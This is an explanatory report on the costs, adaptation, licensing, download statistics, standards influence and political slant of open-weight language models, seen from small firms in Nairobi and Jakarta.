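Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights take up 1,400 gigabytes at 4 bits, or half a byte, per weight. Nvidia's H200 chip holds 141 gigabytes, so ten chips could hold the weights but would have almost no room left for the working memory the model needs while it answers. Servers usually contain eight chips, so in practice a company would use two servers, with sixteen chips in total. K3 uses only a fraction of its weights for any one token, but all of them have to be in memory because different tokens use different weights.

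A model with 30 billion weights needs 15 gigabytes of memory at 4 bits per weight, so it fits on a 24-gigabyte graphics card of the kind people buy for video games.

Storing weights in fewer bits can make a model less accurate. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 at 8 bits instead of the original 16 and reproduced Z.ai's own results on two tests, which suggests that this reduction has little effect on accuracy. Halving again to 4 bits could have a larger effect, especially in a language the model handles poorly, so the Nairobi firm would have to test the compressed version in Swahili.

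### Renting, buying or paying by the token

The Jakarta firm could start with SEA-LION, a family of open-weight models for Southeast Asian languages developed by AI Singapore, a government-funded research programme. AI Singapore's *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4.5-27B-IT*, the page for a version with 27 billion weights, reports that one H100 chip produces 49 tokens a second for a single user, with requests of about 4,000 tokens and answers of about 1,000.

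If the firm handles 1,000 such requests a day, one H100 processing them one at a time would finish in under six hours. The table uses assumed prices of $3 an hour to rent an H100 and $2,000 to buy a suitable consumer card, though real prices vary by provider and country. The per-token price comes from *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4-32B-IT* (2026), where the hosting company Featherless offers a slightly larger, earlier SEA-LION model for $0.41 for input and $1.97 for output, presumably per million tokens.

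| How the firm runs the model | Cost a day | Where clients' contracts go |
|---|---|---|
| Pays a host by the token | $3.60 | To the host's servers |
| Rents one H100 for eight hours | $24 | To a rented machine |
| Rents one H100 around the clock | $72 | To a rented machine |
| Buys a consumer card and keeps it for three years | $1.83, plus electricity and the rest of the computer | They stay in the office |

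The host can charge so little because it serves many customers from the same chip at once. A chip that serves one user at a time produces about 176,000 tokens an hour, so at $3 an hour, a million tokens cost $17. The Jakarta firm would need to run roughly nine requests at once, all day, for the cost of renting a chip to match Featherless's output price. The consumer card is the cheapest option if the compressed model is accurate and fast enough.

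Renting hardware compares less favorably with paying for an API when the models are the largest ones. Sixteen H200s at the same assumed $3 an hour each cost about $35,000 a month. The same money would buy more than a billion output tokens from GPT-5.6 Sol at $30 per million, enough for about 38,000 long answers a day. A national health service might need that many, but a small firm would not.

Developers who pay by the token also benefit most from open models' low prices, because any host can offer the same weights and undercut the others. But the savings depend on the model. In July 2026 the median leading open model was only about 15% cheaper than GPT-5.2, while the cheapest, DeepSeek V4 Flash, was about 90% cheaper, according to the investor Tunguz (2026). A low price per token doesn't guarantee a low price per job either, since some models write much more than others before they answer.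 When CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 with GPT-5.4 mini, a small closed model, DeepSeek's was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with results ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive.

### Where the chips are

Pilz, Sanders and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the United States had about 75% of the computing power of the large AI clusters they could identify, China about 15%, and all other countries together about 10%. These shares are rough because the data covered perhaps a tenth to a fifth of the world's total.

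Developers can rent chips in another country, and a customer in Nairobi would barely notice the extra fraction of a second of delay. The bigger problems are that patients' records leave Kenya and that a foreign company or government can cut off access. Buying the chips avoids both problems, although American chip controls now slow purchases by Indonesian firms.

Even a rich country outside the leading powers has little public computing power by industry standards. Switzerland's Alps supercomputer has 10,752 Nvidia chips and ranks among the ten most powerful in the world on a standard scientific test. The United States agreed to authorise 300,000 chips for Qatar, 28 times as many as Alps has.

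### SEA-LION's move to Qwen

AI Singapore built the third version of its model on Meta's Llama 3.1 and Google's Gemma 2, with 8 and 9 billion weights respectively. The two models, described in the paper *SEA-LION*, support 11 languages, including Khmer, Lao and Burmese, which most developers had neglected.

In November 2025 AI Singapore also adopted a Chinese base model, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, which had been trained on 36 trillion tokens in 119 languages and dialects. The new version was trained on another 100 billion tokens of Southeast Asian text, according to TechNode's *Singapore's national AI program drops Meta model and switches to Alibaba's Qwen* (2025). Alibaba gave technical help, while AI Singapore supplied regional data and ran the tests.

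The extra text was 0.3% of the size of Qwen's original training data, and the additional training probably cost about 0.3% as much as the original. By the usual estimate, it needed roughly 2 × 10^22 operations. An H100 running at 40% of its top speed would take about 13,000 hours to do this, which would cost $40,000 at $3 an hour. By the same method, the original training would cost about $14 million. Neither sum includes salaries, failed experiments or data collection, but the difference explains why a public programme would rather adapt an existing model than train one from scratch.

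AI Singapore's Qwen-based model ranked first among open models with fewer than 200 billion weights on SEA-HELM, a set of tests in Southeast Asian languages. Alibaba Cloud's *Alibaba Qwen Powers AI Singapore Latest LLM* adds that it runs on a laptop with 32 gigabytes of memory. AI Singapore also made a version from Google's Gemma 3, which Google DeepMind's *AI Singapore* lists as first for Tamil and Filipino and fourth of 55 models overall. Alibaba and Google each advertise the ranking in which their own base model does well, so the Jakarta firm should look at the scores for Indonesian. Although the tests are AI Singapore's own, they are more relevant than translated English ones because linguists and native speakers adapted the questions.

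Open weights allow a kind of distillation that closed APIs rarely do. For its latest Qwen-based model, from May 2026, AI Singapore distilled a Qwen model with 397 billion weights into one with 27 billion. It trained the smaller model on the probabilities the larger one gave to possible next tokens, which carry more information than the finished answers used in ordinary distillation. If a sentence could continue with either of two Malay words, the probabilities show that both are acceptable and how likely each is. Closed providers usually reveal few of these probabilities, if any.

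AI Singapore has adapted American, Chinese and Swiss models, although headlines about Singapore dropping Meta made the change sound like a switch of loyalty from one country to another. The programme could keep changing suppliers because it had its own regional text, tests and staff, whichever base model it used. A country that only downloaded finished models would have nothing to carry over to the next one.

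### Apertus, a model trained from the start in the open

Switzerland's two federal institutes of technology and its national supercomputing centre took the expensive route of training a model, Apertus, from scratch. They published the weights, the code and the means to rebuild the training data. Apertus comes in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion weights, both trained on 15 trillion tokens. About 40% of the text was in languages other than English (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025, *Apertus*).

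The team used only openly available data and left out websites whose owners had asked AI crawlers to stay away. It applied the owners' January 2025 choices to older copies of the web too. It also changed the training method to stop the model from memorising long passages word for word.

The main run for the larger model used about 6 million chip-hours. At the assumed $3 per chip-hour, that would cost $18 million, about 450 times the estimate for SEA-LION's extra training. The chips used about 5 gigawatt-hours of electricity. At its largest, the run occupied 4,096 chips, 38% of the supercomputer.

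The Swiss team used 6.7 × 10^24 operations to train Apertus. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10^24 to train Kimi K2.5, which came out four months later and is far more capable. These totals may leave out experiments, but a lack of chips cannot be the whole reason Apertus is weaker. The Swiss team had not yet used the reinforcement learning that makes models better at maths and programming, and its data rules excluded text that other developers use.

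The results for small languages are mixed. The table compares the 70-billion-weight Apertus with Llama 3.3, which is the same size.

| Test | Apertus 70B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Translation from standard Romansh into German | 44.7 | 35.6 |
| Translation from German into Sursilvan, a variety of Romansh | 15.2 | 11.9 |
| Questions about Switzerland | 67.2% | 74.3% |
| Local knowledge in 45 less-tested languages | 41.6% | 45.8% |
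| Programming, best of ten attempts | 73.0% | 95.8% |
| Competition mathematics | 30.8% | 60.3% |

The translation scores measure how closely the output overlaps with a human translation, out of 100. Romansh is one of Switzerland's four official languages and has little text online. Apertus was clearly better than Llama at translating it. Even the 8-billion-weight version of Apertus scored 41.3 from standard Romansh into German, beating a Llama model almost nine times its size. But both large models were much worse at translating into Romansh than from it. Llama also showed more knowledge of Switzerland, so training on more languages did not by itself give Apertus more local knowledge.

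Claims about how many languages a model covers need similar care. Apertus's training text includes 1,811 languages, but the later training on conversations and instructions covers 149, and the tests covered 94. A Kenyan developer who finds a language among the 1,811 knows only that the training text included some of it.

After a year, the Swiss model Apertus had more than 4 million downloads, at least 70 known outside deployments and over 100 derivative versions, according to Ibrahim (2026), in *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype*. The canton of Ticino uses it to translate government documents, including personal ones from the migration office, without sending them to a commercial provider. CSCS (2026) reports that Bajour, a Basel newsroom, uses it to search years of cantonal parliament transcripts. *Apertus becomes the foundation model of Current AI's new chatbot* (Petersen)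 reports that the head of Current AI credits existing open-source parts for a working chatbot in seven weeks.

Other users were less impressed with Apertus. An engineer at the Ticino company Artificialy, which likes the model for translation, estimated that the first version was about two years behind the best American models when it launched. Liip, a Zurich agency that tested it for answering citizens' questions, had not used it in any client project. Version 1.5, released in July 2026, reasons better and handles images and audio, but Liip still found that its answers strayed too far from the sources it was given.

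AI Singapore chose Apertus as the base for one SEA-LION version because researchers can find out exactly what went into it. Leslie Teo, who works there, also told Ibrahim that a truly open model can't use some data, which makes it weaker. A ministry that must account for every training document may accept a weaker model, but the Jakarta firm probably won't, because it mostly cares whether the contract is right.

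### National models in Indonesia, Uganda and Chile

Most countries have adapted existing models at least as often as they have trained new ones from scratch. Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* analyses 50 government-backed language-model projects outside the United States and China, using an index that its author helped CNAS compile. Of the 40 that disclosed their method by January 2026, 17 started from scratch, 19 built on an existing open-weight model, and 4 did both. The projects used Llama 14 times, Mistral's models 7 times, Gemma 6 times and Qwen 5 times.

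Indonesia's Sahabat-AI is one of the models built on Llama. The Jakarta firm has had another local option since October 2026, when the Indonesian technology group GoTo put a model for Indonesian and four regional languages on Hugging Face. The model is free and companies may use it commercially, according to Yeo (2026), in *GoTo makes its Indonesian-language AI available to the public*. The firm might therefore need to do little more than train the model on the firm's contract templates.

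Sunbird AI, a non-profit in Kampala, adapted Qwen 3 models with 14 and 32 billion parameters to Uganda's languages and called the result Sunflower. Its developers argue that worldwide models add languages roughly in order of how many people speak them, so most African languages are added late. They think it is more efficient to cover one country's languages together, and they report better comprehension than other models in most Ugandan languages. These are the developers' own tests, so an independent comparison would be more convincing. Swahili has many speakers and is already better served, so the Nairobi firm has an easier task than one working in a small language.

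Latam-GPT, which the Chilean research centre CENIA coordinates, is built on Llama and meant for all of Latin America. Its dependence on Meta didn't matter much while Meta kept publishing better models. Now that Meta has kept Muse Spark's weights private, the Chilean team can still use its copy of Llama, but will probably need a different base model to build a much stronger successor. AI Singapore's experience suggests that a team can manage such a change if it has maintained its regional text and tests well.

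These projects are modest next to K3, but smaller models also suit places with few chips. *Nations Priced Out of Big AI Are Building With Frugal Models* (Chandran, 2026) describes start-ups and researchers who cannot get the most advanced chips and instead build small models on open weights.

### What the licences allow

Downloaded weights are of little use to a business that is not allowed to sell products built with them. Of the 50 national projects, 26 have permissive licences, 11 have published weights with restrictions such as a ban on commercial use, and 6 have promised weights but not yet released them. Three are closed, and the terms of the other four are unclear.

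| Licence | Example | What it means for an outside developer |
|---|---|---|
| MIT or Apache 2.0 | SEA-LION v4.5, Apertus, gpt-oss | May use, change and sell the model, but must keep the licence notice |
| Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 | Llama-SEA-LION v3 | Must follow Meta's rules on use and begin a published derivative's name with "Llama"; the largest companies need Meta's permission |
| Google's terms for Gemma 3 | The Gemma version of SEA-LION | Must pass Google's restrictions on to anyone who receives a modified version |
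| Non-commercial | Sarvam's models at their launch | May experiment, but cannot put the model in a product |

Meta's rule for the largest companies applies only above 700 million monthly users, so neither firm needs to worry about it. A non-commercial licence is far worse for them, because they could spend months adapting a model they cannot sell.

Some licence terms depend on where a developer is based. Meta's licence for Llama 4 would let someone in Jakarta use the weights, but it gives no rights to individuals living in the European Union or companies based there. Europeans may still use products that others build with the model.

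Developers should read the licences of both the exact version they download and its base model. The Swiss institutes behind Apertus released it under Apache 2.0, which grants copyright permission irrevocably, so they could not withdraw that permission from people who already have the model and follow the terms. They could still release the next version on different terms. SEA-LION's MIT licence is also generous, but AI Singapore warns that it has not trained version 4.5 for safety and accepts no liability, so a clinic that used the model would have to add its own safeguards.

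### What weights do not provide

Ticino's translation service and the models that run on laptops are good evidence that open-weight models can keep data private and work offline. A nurse in a village without an internet connection can use a small model to draft notes that nobody outside the clinic sees. The evidence that developers can adapt open models is also strong, since teams with far less money than Alibaba have made its models better at their own languages. Savings are less certain, because a firm that runs a large model for a few customers can easily pay more than it would for an API.

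Developers who use open weights still need electricity to run them. Adapting a model takes little. SEA-LION's extra 100 billion tokens would need about 9 megawatt-hours at 700 watts a chip, compared with 5,000 megawatt-hours for Apertus. Serving a large model requires a steady supply. Sixteen H200s can draw 11 kilowatts, excluding cooling, and a power cut stops the service for all its users.

Local data is often harder to get than chips. A firm can rent chips in minutes, but it has no comparable way to get thousands of accurate clinical notes in Swahili with the patients' consent. Someone also has to write tests in the language so the firm can tell whether fine-tuning has improved the model or made it worse.

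Skilled people are also in short supply. AI Singapore lists 41 people on the team for its latest model. The Nairobi firm could manage with far fewer, since it only has to adapt a model for one job, but it still needs somebody who can maintain the software around the model. When Liip's test system gave a wrong figure for Zurich's population, the error came partly from the search software, which had passed an out-of-date document to Apertus. If the Nairobi firm's tool retrieved an old list of a patient's medicines, fine-tuning the model would not fix the resulting note.

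## Whether widely used models shape standards

Officials in Washington and Beijing both expect the country whose AI is most widely used to set the global rules. The White House says in its AI Action Plan that it hopes American open models will become global standards. In NIST's September 2025 *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick listed "setting the standards" first among the ways his department would keep the United States ahead.

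The Chinese government's 2017 AI plan proposed using joint research bases and international standards to help Chinese companies sell abroad, according to *Guided Intelligence*, a China Media Project study by Colville, Yang and colleagues. In 2018 Gao Wen, a scientist who had led a Politburo study session on AI, wrote that whoever opens up new areas of AI "will command greater discourse power on the international stage".

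*Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, finds that Chinese models already benefit from the kind of network effect OpenAI hoped to create with its own open models. It is less obvious how having many users leads to power over rules.

### Whose models developers download

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), the most careful count of downloads, tracked about 1,500 language models on Hugging Face and assigned each to the country where its developer is headquartered. Chinese models overtook American ones in total downloads in the summer of 2025, and the gap has grown quickly since. Other counts also put China ahead, but by very different margins.

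| What the count covers | Period | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloads of about 1,500 language models | November 2023 to March 2026 | 1.15 billion | 723 million |
| Downloads of all kinds of model | August 2024 to August 2025 | 17.1% | 15.8% |
| Downloads of models less than a year old | 2025 | 44.2% | 27.9% |
| New models adapted from the 1,500 | February 2026 | 70% | At most 26% |

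The two middle rows come from separate articles in The Decoder. Their shares differ so much partly because one counts only recent models, which excludes old American models that still get many downloads, such as Google's BERT from 2018. Many models also have no clear nationality. Hugging Face (2026) attributes about half of all downloads in its history to models from individuals or from groups spread across several countries. It puts the Chinese share at 41% for the year to March 2026.

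Most of China's lead comes from Alibaba's Qwen. Hugging Face's August report, which Constellation Research quotes, counts 151,448 models derived from Qwen, 2.6 times as many as from all of Meta's models. Developers were adding roughly 200 a day. *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026) reports that Alibaba itself claims more than 300,000. The count depends heavily on how a derivative is defined. In March, Hugging Face counted 113,000 models in the Qwen family, but over 200,000 if it included every model with a Qwen tag.

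The download totals are just as hard to reconcile. Rai reports more than 3 billion downloads of Alibaba's models in six months, while Lambert and Brand counted 942 million for Qwen from November 2023 to March 2026. Growth can explain some of the gap, as can Lambert and Brand's exclusion of image generators and other models that do not write text.

### Why downloads are a weak measure of use

Hugging Face records a download whenever software requests a model's files. Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* calls this count "a very noisy metric", though still the best available. If the Nairobi firm downloads a model once and serves 200 clinics from its own computers, it adds one to the total, while a student whose test program fetches a tiny model every night adds 365 a year.

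This inflates the figures for small models. Models with fewer than 10 billion weights made up about three-quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand tracked. In February 2026, six small Qwen models had about as many downloads as all the models from OpenAI, Nvidia, Mistral, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Z.ai combined.

The results change when Lambert and Brand compare each model with others of similar size and age. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and one of Nvidia's Nemotron models then reach 17 to 20 times the benchmark for their size, while DeepSeek V3.2 falls well below its benchmark. American developers have released fewer open models, but some of the large ones are very popular.

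Derivatives are better evidence because making one takes work. The models researchers choose are also useful evidence. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) examines scientific papers that used only one model family. Where that family was open-weight, it was Chinese in 60.5% of cases, and Qwen alone accounted for about half.

All these figures classify models by where their developers are based, not where their users are, so a Chinese model's large total does not prove that it has influence in Kenya. Hugging Face finds that people tend to use models from their own region most, so some of Qwen's lead probably reflects use inside China.

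### Tokens and money

OpenRouter, an American company that sells access to many developers' models through one API, has better data on actual use. Its *State of AI 2026* (2026) covers 3.13 quadrillion tokens from December 2025 to November 2026. Open-weight models' share of weekly tokens rose from 31% to 78% over that period. Seven of the ten most used developers of open-weight models are Chinese, and they account for 83% of open-weight tokens, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenRouter年度报告* (2026).

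In the week ending 22 November, leading Chinese models handled 111 trillion of OpenRouter's 210 trillion tokens, or 53%, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter*.

But customers on the platform still spend nearly three-quarters of their money on closed models. Even if Chinese developers' models earned all the rest, they would account for little more than a quarter of spending.

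Token counts also overstate the number of people involved. By November, software agents accounted for 79% of tokens but only 21% of requests, because an agent sends its earlier instructions, files and results back to the model at every step. In October, an agent's average request contained 86,200 tokens, compared with about 3,500 for a person's. One company with a busy coding agent can use more tokens than thousands of people asking questions.

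OpenRouter acknowledges that it is not the whole market. Its customers can switch models easily, so they are probably more sensitive to price than a bank with a long contract with OpenAI. Still, Chinese models lead other open-weight models in downloads, derivatives, research papers and tokens, and four such different measures are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction. Most of the money spent on OpenRouter, however, still goes to closed models.

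### Who decides on a standard

Politicians use the word "standards" for at least three things, and a popular model has a different route into each.

| Kind of standard | Who decides | How an open model can matter | What a firm in Nairobi or Jakarta can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal: published by ISO and IEC, the ITU or the European bodies | Mostly national standards bodies or governments | Its developer can send experts and propose text | Join its country's committee, if there is one |
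| De facto: software interfaces, agent protocols, chip software | The people who write the software, and everyone who chooses to use it | Other developers adapt their software to run it | Use it, propose changes, or write an alternative |
| Political: treaties, resolutions and declarations | Governments | Governments may decide to regulate or promote it | Lobby its own government |

ISO and IEC, two international bodies, write most formal AI standards through a joint committee called SC 42. Its members are national standards bodies, such as Kenya's KEBS and Indonesia's BSN, rather than companies. A country that joins as a participating member gets one vote, the same as the United States or China.

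A proposal needs support from two-thirds of the participating members that vote on it, and several of them must promise to work on it. Experts then write drafts, and the members comment on them. A draft international standard passes if two-thirds of the participating members' votes are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against, ignoring abstentions. If the only voters are 30 participating members, eight votes against block it. Neither leading power can pass a standard alone, and neither gets extra votes for its models' share of downloads.

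Companies can pay to join the ITU, attend its meetings and propose text, but the governments of its 194 member states have the final say on recommendations that affect regulation. Chinese companies have used this route for years. The Financial Times reported in December 2019 that ZTE, Dahua and China Telecom were among those proposing ITU standards for facial recognition, and that developing countries often adopt ITU standards as policy. The companies gained influence by sending people and drafts to meetings, more than three years before Alibaba released its first Qwen model.

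In Europe, CEN and CENELEC are writing standards to support the EU's AI Act. Their members are national standards bodies, and larger countries' votes carry more weight. A third European body, ETSI, lets companies join directly. Once the European Commission officially lists a standard, regulators presume that a company following it meets the matching parts of the law. A Kenyan firm that wants to sell a high-risk AI system in Germany therefore has good reason to follow the standard, but Kenya has no vote on it. The Commission asked for the AI standards in 2023, with a deadline of April 2025, which CEN and CENELEC missed.

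Popular models also have little scope to influence many formal standards. ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets out how an organisation should manage AI, for example by assigning responsibility and assessing risks. The Jakarta firm could meet it using Qwen, gpt-oss or a closed model.

### The Model Context Protocol, from proposal to adoption

The clearest recent case of a new AI standard began with a closed-model company. The standard gives AI applications a common way to connect to outside tools, such as a calendar or a patient database. Without it, somebody has to write a separate connection between each application and each tool, so ten applications and fifty tools would need 500 connections. If each application and tool supports the standard once, 60 implementations are enough.

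Anthropic published such a method, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), in November 2024. A small program called a server connects to a tool and lists what the tool can do. The AI application includes this list in the model's input. If the model outputs a request to look up a patient's last visit, the application sends the request to the server and returns the answer to the model. The protocol fixes the form of these messages, so the same server works with any application that follows it.

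Anthropic made the protocol free for anyone to use. OpenAI, its main competitor, adopted it in March 2025, and Google said in April that it would do the same. Later that month Alibaba announced that its Qwen3 models had better support for it. No standards body had voted to adopt the protocol. Each company could see that people were writing servers for MCP and that supporting it would make those servers available to its own customers.

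In December 2025 Anthropic gave the Model Context Protocol (MCP) to a new foundation that it had set up with OpenAI and the payments company Block within the Linux Foundation. Anyone can propose a change, including an engineer in Nairobi with no connection to the Kenya Bureau of Standards, and a group of maintainers decides whether to accept it. The process is more open to proposals than an ISO committee's, but its decisions are less open, because countries have no votes and the maintainers choose their successors.

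MCP could still become a formal standard. ISO and IEC have a faster procedure for existing specifications. Another Linux Foundation project, the SPDX format for listing software components, became ISO/IEC 5962 this way in 2021. If MCP took the same route, national standards bodies would vote on text that a few companies and volunteers had already written.

MCP came from an American company that keeps its models' weights private, not from a developer of widely used open models. Alibaba adapted Qwen to it in 2025, even though, according to Lambert and Brand, Qwen had overtaken Llama in 2024 as the most common base for new derivatives. MCP spread because it was useful and free, and because the company behind it had many customers who write software.

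### Who benefits from a de facto standard

The inventor of a standard does not always gain much power from it. OpenAI designed the message format for its own API, and so many programs came to use it that DeepSeek made its API compatible. The shared format made it easier for OpenAI's customers to leave, since a firm can now switch to DeepSeek by changing a web address, an API key and a model name, then testing the results.

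Open weights have shaped some conventions more directly. In March 2023 Georgi Gerganov, a Bulgarian programmer, wrote a program called llama.cpp to run Meta's first Llama model on an ordinary laptop. The project's file format, GGUF, became a common way to distribute compressed models, including Qwen. GGUF is good evidence that a widely available model can lead to a standard. But the format came from the project of a programmer outside the leading powers, and it did not stop developers from leaving Llama for Qwen.

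Chip software works differently, because Nvidia alone decides what CUDA does and CUDA runs best on Nvidia's chips. A popular model can put pressure on chipmakers, who do not want to sell a chip that runs it badly. In August 2025 DeepSeek announced that its V3.1 model used UE8M0 FP8, a number format designed for the next generation of Chinese chips. That gave Chinese chipmakers a reason to support the format. DeepSeek's popularity may have helped to spread a standard, but the format's method of scaling numbers came from a 2023 specification written in large part by American companies, including Nvidia, AMD, Intel, Meta and Microsoft.

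These cases suggest that the claim is partly right for de facto standards. Wide use can determine which convention becomes the standard, but it gives a country lasting power only if a company keeps control of the convention, as Nvidia does with CUDA. Anyone can copy open models and free file formats, which is largely why they spread.

### What the race framing has produced

The AI Action Plan treats international bodies as a place to resist China. It says that many of them have proposed burdensome rules, and that Chinese companies have tried to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. It tells the State and Commerce departments to use America's position in these bodies to promote innovation and American values and to counter "authoritarian influence". In February 2026 CAISI started an initiative on standards for AI agents, partly to support American leadership in international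 standards bodies.

China's Global AI Governance Action Plan, which has a friendlier tone, calls on the ITU, ISO and IEC to speed up work on standards for safety, industry and ethics, and encourages more dialogue between national standards bodies. China has also founded the World AI Cooperation Organization and proposed automatic export licences for work on international standards. Both governments use existing bodies to advance their own interests, but China says more about helping developing countries take part.

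The US and Chinese governments also met to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024. In September 2026 they made it part of their trade talks for the first time, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). During Xi Jinping's state visit later that month, they agreed to hold another round in November and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, as Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reports. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares this channel to a nuclear hotline.

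The dialogue's stated purpose is to exchange views on risks and benefits, not to write technical standards. No other country takes part, so if the two governments ever agreed on which models are too dangerous to publish, their decision would affect firms in Nairobi and Jakarta without any input from those firms' governments.

### What the shared-access framing has produced

The UN lets more countries take part, but its new AI bodies cannot make binding rules. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve as individuals rather than government representatives. No more than two can come from the same country. The panel's reports must be relevant to policy without telling governments what to do. In February 2026 the General Assembly approved the members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against.

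Every UN member can take part in the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, along with companies, researchers and campaign groups. The resolution that created it scheduled meetings for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Kenya and Indonesia can use the meetings to say what they want from AI rules, but the Dialogue cannot require anything of a company or a government. The New Delhi texts of February 2026 are also voluntary.

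The Council of Europe's convention on AI, a treaty that can bind the countries that ratify it, opened for signature in September 2024. It covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The council's 46 members negotiated it with 11 other countries, including the United States and Japan. China, Kenya and Indonesia were not among the 11, though countries outside Europe can ask to join.

On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026).

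Two weeks later the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). Guterres cannot make governments negotiate, and the United States said at the New Delhi summit that it rejected global governance of AI.

Governments get into the negotiations at these bodies because they are UN members or useful allies, or because they organised the meeting. Open models are mainly a subject for them to discuss. This pattern does not fit the idea that popular models bring political power. China leads in the use of open models but did not sign the Paris Call, which France organised even though its models have far fewer users.

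### Political content in Chinese models

A model could also spread a country's views without changing any standard. If thousands of firms build on the same weights, their products can end up with the same default answers to questions about Taiwan, even though few people chose those answers.

In its evaluation of DeepSeek, CAISI found that the Chinese models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American ones. The rates were fairly low for one of the models, DeepSeek V3.1. It agreed with the party's talking points in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese answers, compared with 2–3% for American models, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*.

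Language made an even bigger difference in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, from December 2025. Answers from Moonshot AI's model agreed with about 26% of the talking points in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. CAISI had changed its questions, so these scores are not comparable with the earlier ones. CAISI did not test Swahili or Indonesian.

CAISI is in an awkward position because the AI Action Plan told it to look for Chinese influence, and Lutnick used the DeepSeek results to argue that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". A test made up of Chinese talking points also cannot show whether American models favour the US government's views.

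However, others have found similar problems. A 2026 study in the journal PNAS Nexus tested nine models on 145 politically sensitive questions, according to CEIAS, a Central European institute that studies Asia. Chinese models refused to answer 30–60% of the time, compared with 0–3% for Western models. Estonia's foreign intelligence service found that DeepSeek left out key facts about Estonian security and added Chinese propaganda, according to CEPA, a Washington think tank.

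Colville and colleagues worry less about refusals, which are easy to notice, than about what the Chinese Communist Party calls "guidance", where a model answers smoothly but chooses facts that suit Beijing. They tested models from ten companies, including some that other developers had built on Chinese models, and found none completely free of it. The Swedish Psychological Defence Agency funded the study. Because the study was qualitative, it shows that guidance is common among the models tested but not how often a user would encounter it.

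The Nairobi firm's medical notes will seldom touch on any of this. The Jakarta firm might see it in a contract with a company in Taipei, if the model adds "Province of China" to the address. ISO's standard list of country names uses similar wording, which it takes from the UN. A government got its preferred wording into that formal standard through diplomacy, decades before language models existed.

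### Bias in American models

American models also have a slant. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) gave ten Chinese and ten American models two surveys of moral and social values and compared their answers with those of thousands of people in both countries. All twenty models answered more like Americans than like Chinese people. Asking in Chinese, or telling the model to act as a Chinese person, changed the results only slightly.

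This complicates the fear that Chinese models will spread Chinese values. A Kenyan school that uses Qwen may get Beijing's view of Taiwan but something closer to an American view of family or religion. The study compared the models only with Americans and Chinese people, so it does not show how well either set of models matches Kenyans' views.

*Insidious by Design* (McKenna and Tshuma, 2026) comes closer to that question. The two South African researchers asked ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Copilot to write stories about people whose names suggested a particular race and gender, and to answer questions about "development". They found racial hierarchies and Western assumptions in the answers. Their study was small and included no Chinese models, so it does not show that American models are worse than Chinese ones in this respect.

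American models have absorbed some Chinese state media. In a Nature paper reported by Fortune (2026), researchers got several Claude and GPT models to reproduce distinctive phrases from it, at rates from 3% to nearly 10%. A test for any trace of Chinese guidance, like Colville and colleagues', might therefore find some in American models too.

### How far fine-tuning changes a model's politics

Developers train a model in two broad stages: pretraining on a huge amount of text, which produces a "base" model, and post-training, which teaches it how to answer people. *It's the Humans, Not the Data* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) compared the base and finished versions of seven open-weight models from seven laboratories by making them choose between countries in matched scenarios. It found that the bias towards particular countries came from post-training. The language of the question also mattered,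 as France's Mistral favoured France only when asked in French.

This is encouraging for outside developers, because many companies also publish the base version. A team with enough money and skill can do its own post-training on it.

Developers can also change a finished model. Several groups have trained DeepSeek's R1 on factual answers to questions it used to avoid, and others have edited its weights. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) reports that both methods reduced refusals and kept most of the model's ability. It concludes that the censorship is neither a removable layer nor a permanent part of the model. But training a model to stop refusing is easier than finding every subject on which it leaves something out, and Colville and colleagues report that versions of DeepSeek with the censorship supposedly removed still gave guided answers.

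The evidence conflicts on whether distillation, which trains a new model on another model's answers, passes on censorship. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that the San Francisco company CTGT distilled a new model from DeepSeek V4 Flash and compared the two on 152 pairs of questions, each matching a question about China with a similar one that did not mention it. The DeepSeek model answered that there was no evidence of Uyghur detention camps, while the new model answered that the evidence showed they existed. However, *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which models distilled from DeepSeek's R1 inherited its censorship.

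Both results could be right. CTGT tested only one pair of models and designed the new one for financial work, so the new model's training may have included little political content to copy. DeepSeek made most of its own distilled versions of R1 from Qwen models, which may already have had some political training.

Ordinary fine-tuning is unlikely to help much. Training a model on three thousand Swahili clinical notes, for example, will not change its answers about Taiwan. A newsroom in Jakarta that builds on Qwen would need to test the model on such subjects directly. It could ask in Indonesian about the waters near the Natuna Islands, where China's claims overlap with Indonesia's, and then ask the same questions about a dispute that does not involve China. Because the weights are open, the newsroom could try to correct a bad answer.

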